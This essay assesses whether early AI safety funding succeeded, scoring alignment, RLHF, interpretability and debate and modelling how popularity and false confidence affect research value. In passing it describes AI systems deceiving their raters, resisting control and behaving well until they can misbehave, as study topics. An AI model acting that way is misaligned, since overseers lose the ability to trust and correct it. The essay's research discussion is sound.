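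By 2021 Open Philanthropy was asking for more specific results. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* defined alignment as building systems that are more capable than their designers and "robustly try to do what their designers intended". The foundation wanted ways to use human feedback on work that people would otherwise find too hard or slow to judge, and research towards reverse engineering neural networks. Even this very technical goal was partly about winning support, since Olah, who wrote the section on interpretability, thought that fully understanding one modern network might make society much more willing to invest in this work.

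Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million in 2025 for work in 21 areas. It warned that sufficiently capable systems could defeat RLHF by deceiving the people who rate them, and that researchers had found few cases where interpretability outperformed black-box methods. Open Philanthropy was "far from confident" that any existing technique would still work on systems far beyond human ability. Yet it set a higher bar for three topics, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and advised applicants to choose other topics if they could. It acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew well.

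### How the four ideas score

The funders' aims fall into four groups:

- A hearing: mainstream researchers take the danger, or work related to it, seriously.
- People: technically strong researchers join the field.
- Influence: companies that build advanced AI do something differently.
- An answer: somebody finds a way to keep a very capable system under control, or shows convincingly why the known ways will fail.

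An idea can gain attention, researchers and influence even after most of its users have dropped its original aim. Someone who learns to train chatbots, for example, may later work on tasks that people can't judge. But research that no longer addresses the original danger can help solve it only by accident or by producing a tool that someone else uses to solve it. The Future of Life Institute paid for early work, but that work helps with the danger only if someone builds on it.

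| Idea | A hearing | People | Influence on companies | An answer to the first danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Yes, including a special track at a major conference | Many, with no count of those who share the first aim | Some, such as tests of whether models resist control | No |
| Feedback training | Yes | Many, mostly improving products | Very large, since it became standard training | No, since it relies on raters who can judge the answer |
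| Interpretability | Yes | Hundreds | Some, in checks before release | In part, for problems that people already suspect |
| Debate | Mostly for work on accuracy | A small group | Little visible so far | Not yet, though it helps some weak judges |

These scores describe outcomes and don't measure how far the funders caused them. Open Philanthropy believed the Future of Life Institute's programme would have gone ahead without its money. About eight of the 37 projects that eventually received grants were below the funding cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. OpenAI did the early work on RLHF and debate during the years of the $30 million grant, but that money was for general support and OpenAI had other donors. Researchers were making saliency maps before any of these grants.

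The evidence about people is also incomplete. To judge whether popularity helped, we would want to know how many researchers entered through product work and later moved to the original problem, and how many went the other way. The funders' influence is even harder to measure. Karnofsky has since said that the OpenAI grant gave his foundation a part in important early decisions, but an outsider can't easily tell which of those decisions would have gone differently without the grant.

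The last column has some support from an early funder, the Future of Life Institute. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside reviewers graded nine AI companies. On existential safety, two companies got a D+, one a D and six an F. The average was 0.4 on a scale where a D is worth 1 and a C is worth 2, compared with 1.3 for current harms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers gave the companies credit for interpretability research and for monitoring models' written reasoning, though existential safety was the weakest category.

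Company grades measure research only indirectly. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, and the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the results suggest that companies can adopt several of the original tools without convincing informed critics that they could control a much more capable system.

### The case for calling it success

In 2016, researchers who took the danger seriously had trouble getting others to listen. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers dismissive of the problem and others reluctant to work on it because they feared being associated with MIRI. If a broader meaning of "alignment" removed that stigma, people who cared about the original problem could work on it openly in ordinary university departments and companies.

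There was also less to work on in 2016, when Karnofsky wrote that he saw relatively few projects ready for funding. He later joined Anthropic, and in an interview with Wiblin he listed 39 projects he was keen to see and said the field now had large amounts of useful, well-defined work. His job gives him reason to think well of what companies like Anthropic are doing, but other evidence supports his claim. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It said lack of staff was its main constraint.

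Companies also paid to develop RLHF, which the original programme needed anyway. Christiano had worked on it as a first step towards harder schemes such as debate.

Ideas that nobody adopts may keep their meaning but have no effect. The foundation's advisers agreed in 2016 that MIRI's theoretical agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others founded in 2026, is much more sympathetic to theory, but notes that no alignment theory nonprofit has yet changed how companies train their largest models.

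Irving's career illustrates what adoption can bring. He worked on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed debate, led teams building language models, and became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. Resolution cites this record as a reason good theorists might join. One career doesn't show how common this path is, but industry experience evidently didn't stop him from returning to the original problem and raising $160 million to work on it.

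### The case against

A popular name attracts proposals from people who mainly want the money. After its experience with the 2015 programme, Open Philanthropy became more worried about researchers who present their existing work as relevant to safety and then carry on as before. It named no projects, but the Future of Life Institute's list of AI safety publications for 2016 includes a paper on grouping similar situations together so that an artificial agent can plan further ahead. The institute's summary doesn't explain how this improves safety, and planning further ahead sounds like a gain in capabilities, which the call for proposals had excluded. The researchers may have had a safety purpose that the summary left out.

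Large funding totals can hide the same problem. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 covered technical research, security and building up the field. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS, puts the technical team's share at over $150 million. Neither figure shows how much money reached work on controlling systems more capable than people.

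In the essay defending his work on RLHF, Christiano rejected any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and said that research needs an argument that it helps to prevent important failures. Making a chatbot more pleasant to use wouldn't meet that standard on its own. He was enthusiastic about some further work on human feedback, such as getting correct answers in areas where overseers can't judge the result and no other feedback exists. He also wanted to see laboratory examples of models that behave well until they get a chance to misbehave.

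Companies may also adopt the same few approaches and leave the rest. Resolution argues that safety research at the leading laboratories "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Its founders stayed outside those laboratories partly because they expected urgent work on current models to pull them away from theory. They had a reason to emphasise this gap, since they were asking for money to fill it. But OpenAI seems to agree that something is missing. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the British government's Alignment Project, partly to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the big laboratories.

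Adoption has also made the remaining work more expensive. Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries so they can compete for talent. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer. A researcher who might have worked on an unpopular theory for a modest salary in 2014 can now earn far more by improving a commercial model.

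The most serious objection is that the early money made the danger worse. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, published soon after Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, described two ways this could happen. If OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, a strong competitor would make DeepMind less willing to slow down and check its work, and publishing the results would help less careful groups catch up. If the research wasn't relevant, OpenAI would still draw money, attention and talent away from people working on long-term alignment. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and a new alignment centre at Berkeley combined.

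Hoffman thought the second possibility more likely. Events have been closer to the first, since OpenAI became one of the leading developers and its success with ChatGPT intensified competition. But that doesn't show that the grant was responsible. Readers replied at the time that Google Brain, Facebook and others were already in the race, and that DeepMind's victory over a Go champion had stirred up more interest in Asia than OpenAI had. Another reader argued that people who had ignored MIRI's warnings would listen to the same warnings from a laboratory doing excellent research. And since OpenAI had other sources of money, the foundation's $30 million may have affected its safety work more than its pace.

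Hoffman also predicted that organisations working on long-term alignment would find it harder to raise money and attract talent. The grant to Resolution counts against the fundraising prediction, at least by 2026. The prediction about talent seems more accurate, given the salaries. It is hard to say how much one grant in 2017 affected either result.

The growth of AI companies may be paying for work on the unsolved part. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of donations depended on AI companies going public. That would be a benefit of commercial success, but it ties the critics' income to the companies they criticise. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding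 if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. One reply was that safety money might matter less in that world, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

### A hundred papers become five thousand

Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year under one name, all of them on the idea's original aim. The idea then becomes popular, and researchers publish 5,000 papers a year under the same name, 5% of them on the original aim. The number of papers a year on that aim has risen from 100 to 250, even though their share has fallen from 100% to 5%.

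The number of relevant papers matters most to someone who wants the problem solved and knows where to look. If each relevant paper has a 1 in 500 chance of containing a crucial result, the chance of at least one in a year rises from 18% to 39%. The other 4,750 papers don't reduce that chance if people can still find the useful ones.

The share matters to anyone who relies on the name. If a government spends $20 million on research under that name and divides it in the same proportions as the papers, $1 million goes to the first aim. A student who picks a supervisor at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding one who works on it. If a conference assigns three reviewers at random to a paper on the first aim, there is a 14% chance that any of them works on the same problem. The others, even if they are excellent scientists, may not see why the paper matters. Over time this could reduce the amount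 of work on the first aim, as well as its share, because researchers need publications and jobs.

Comparing the 250 papers on the first aim with the earlier 100 can also mislead, because the better comparison is with the number there would have been without the popularity. If that number would have stayed at 100, popularity added 150 papers. If a small, serious field would have grown to 300, popularity reduced the total by 50. We can't observe what would have happened, which is one reason people who agree about the present can disagree about whether the funders succeeded.

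The papers also have to be about as useful as before. If the 250 are on average only 40% as useful as the original 100, there has been no gain, since 40% of 250 is 100. That could happen if researchers choose easier versions of the problem to satisfy reviewers who don't share their aim.

### How much speed or false confidence would cancel the gain

Suppose that dangerous AI would have arrived in 20 years if the idea had stayed obscure. At 100 relevant papers a year, researchers would have written 2,000 by then. If the idea's popularity raises the rate to 250 a year, they reach 2,000 in eight years, so popularity would have to bring the danger forward by 12 years to cancel the gain. Habryka and Christiano's estimates for ChatGPT and RLHF ranged from a few days to 16 weeks. Losing 16 weeks would mean about 77 fewer papers out of the 5,000 that researchers would otherwise write in 20 years.

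Adoption's large apparent advantage here depends on a big increase in relevant work. If popularity raised the number of relevant papers only from 100 to 105 a year, researchers would need about 19 years to write 2,000 of them instead of 20, and a speed-up of about 11 months would cancel the gain.

It also assumes that more people can do the work faster. If the solution requires ten discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and takes two years, more papers don't help much, and losing even 16 weeks means dangerous AI arrives before the last discovery. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 call that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to produce useful techniques. So the objection about speed is stronger for someone who thinks the answer must come from slow theoretical work than for someone who expects many small practical improvements.

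False confidence could cancel the gain without any change in speed. Suppose a very capable system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer releases it. The developer is worried, so the chance of release is only 60%, which makes the overall risk 12%. Better research then lowers the chance that a release causes a catastrophe to 15%. If the developer stays as cautious as before, the overall risk falls to 9%. But if hearing that the system is "aligned" raises the chance of release to 80%, the overall risk returns to 12%, and any further rise in confidence makes it higher than it was at the start.

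These figures are invented, and they leave out the benefits of releasing a safe system. They also assume that the developer can't tell which systems are dangerous, since a developer who could would hold those back. The comparison is still useful because it shows that, in the first example, a speed-up has to be enormous to outweigh a large gain in research, while a fairly ordinary change in confidence can outweigh a substantial gain in safety. Nobody has measured how much a reassuring name affects such decisions. A funder worried about dilution would probably learn more from studying this effect than from another estimate of how many weeks RLHF saved.

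### What a funder could specify in advance

A funder can decide what its own grants are for, even if it can't stop other people from using a word in a new way. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call is a good model. Applicants had to describe the result they hoped for and explain how it would help prevent particular failures, such as a system deceiving the people who evaluate it, or otherwise reduce the chance of losing control to AI. Open Philanthropy promised to examine these explanations critically and required a progress report every six months. A funder could ask for the same explanation again in the final report, when the researchers know what they did. If the explanation has changed, the funder can decide whether the new purpose is still worth paying for.

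Funders need to define success as carefully as they explain their rationale. Olah described an imaginary breakthrough in which researchers find that 0.1% of a model is responsible for social reasoning, so that any deliberate attempt to mislead people would show up there. That is more useful than asking for "progress in interpretability", because a reader can tell whether it has happened. Open Philanthropy planned to use looser tests for its partnership with OpenAI. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk. A company could meet both tests by hiring more safety researchers, whatever they worked on.

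Failure should count as a result too. Resolution says it will use its $160 million either to make progress towards alignment that people can justifiably trust or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Accepting either outcome makes it less tempting to redefine the goal if the original one proves too difficult. Of the total, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Those conditions control how fast the organisation grows, but they don't test whether its research still addresses the original danger.

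For a grant on debate, the terms might look like this:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Danger | People can't judge the work of systems that know much more than they do |
| Test of success | After training through debate, a model gives fewer false answers to questions its judge couldn't settle alone |
| Evidence against the idea | Debaters learn to persuade the judge of falsehoods, and the opposing side can't correct them |
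| Part that companies may neglect | Theory about whether practical training leads to honest debate |
| When to move on | Companies or government agencies pay for the same tests |

The fourth row is there because Resolution describes debate as useless if honest play is the best strategy in theory but training can't produce it in practice. A team that wants higher scores on school mathematics has little reason to investigate whether training produces honest play.

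The Future of Life Institute could have stopped funding each kind of work once others supported it, and used the money for whatever they left out. For feedback training, that would have meant leaving chatbot improvements to companies and funding research on answers that raters can't check. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) takes a similar approach by inviting founders to work on unsolved problems "that no one owns".

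Such work is hard to judge, and a funder that compares it with more familiar projects will usually choose the familiar ones. The higher bar for new approaches in the 2025 call shows how this can happen even at a foundation that understands the problem. One remedy is to reserve part of the budget for research that companies are unlikely to adopt, and have different people evaluate it. This will waste some money. The foundation's advisers spent a great deal of time on MIRI's papers and remained unconvinced, then a single enthusiastic review helped increase the foundation's support for MIRI severalfold. A funder could at least decide beforehand what evidence would change its mind. The foundation did this in part in 2016, when it said it was unlikely to keep supporting MIRI for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

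A funder's terms could specify the danger and the test, but they should let researchers change everything else, including the method. In 2016 few people could have guessed that language models would become the main place to study human feedback, so a contract that required simulated robots would have been a mistake. Under terms that specified only the danger and the test, the foundation could have used its three-year review of OpenAI in 2020 to check whether anyone there was still trying to supervise work that people can't judge, and it would have found that at least part of Christiano's team was.
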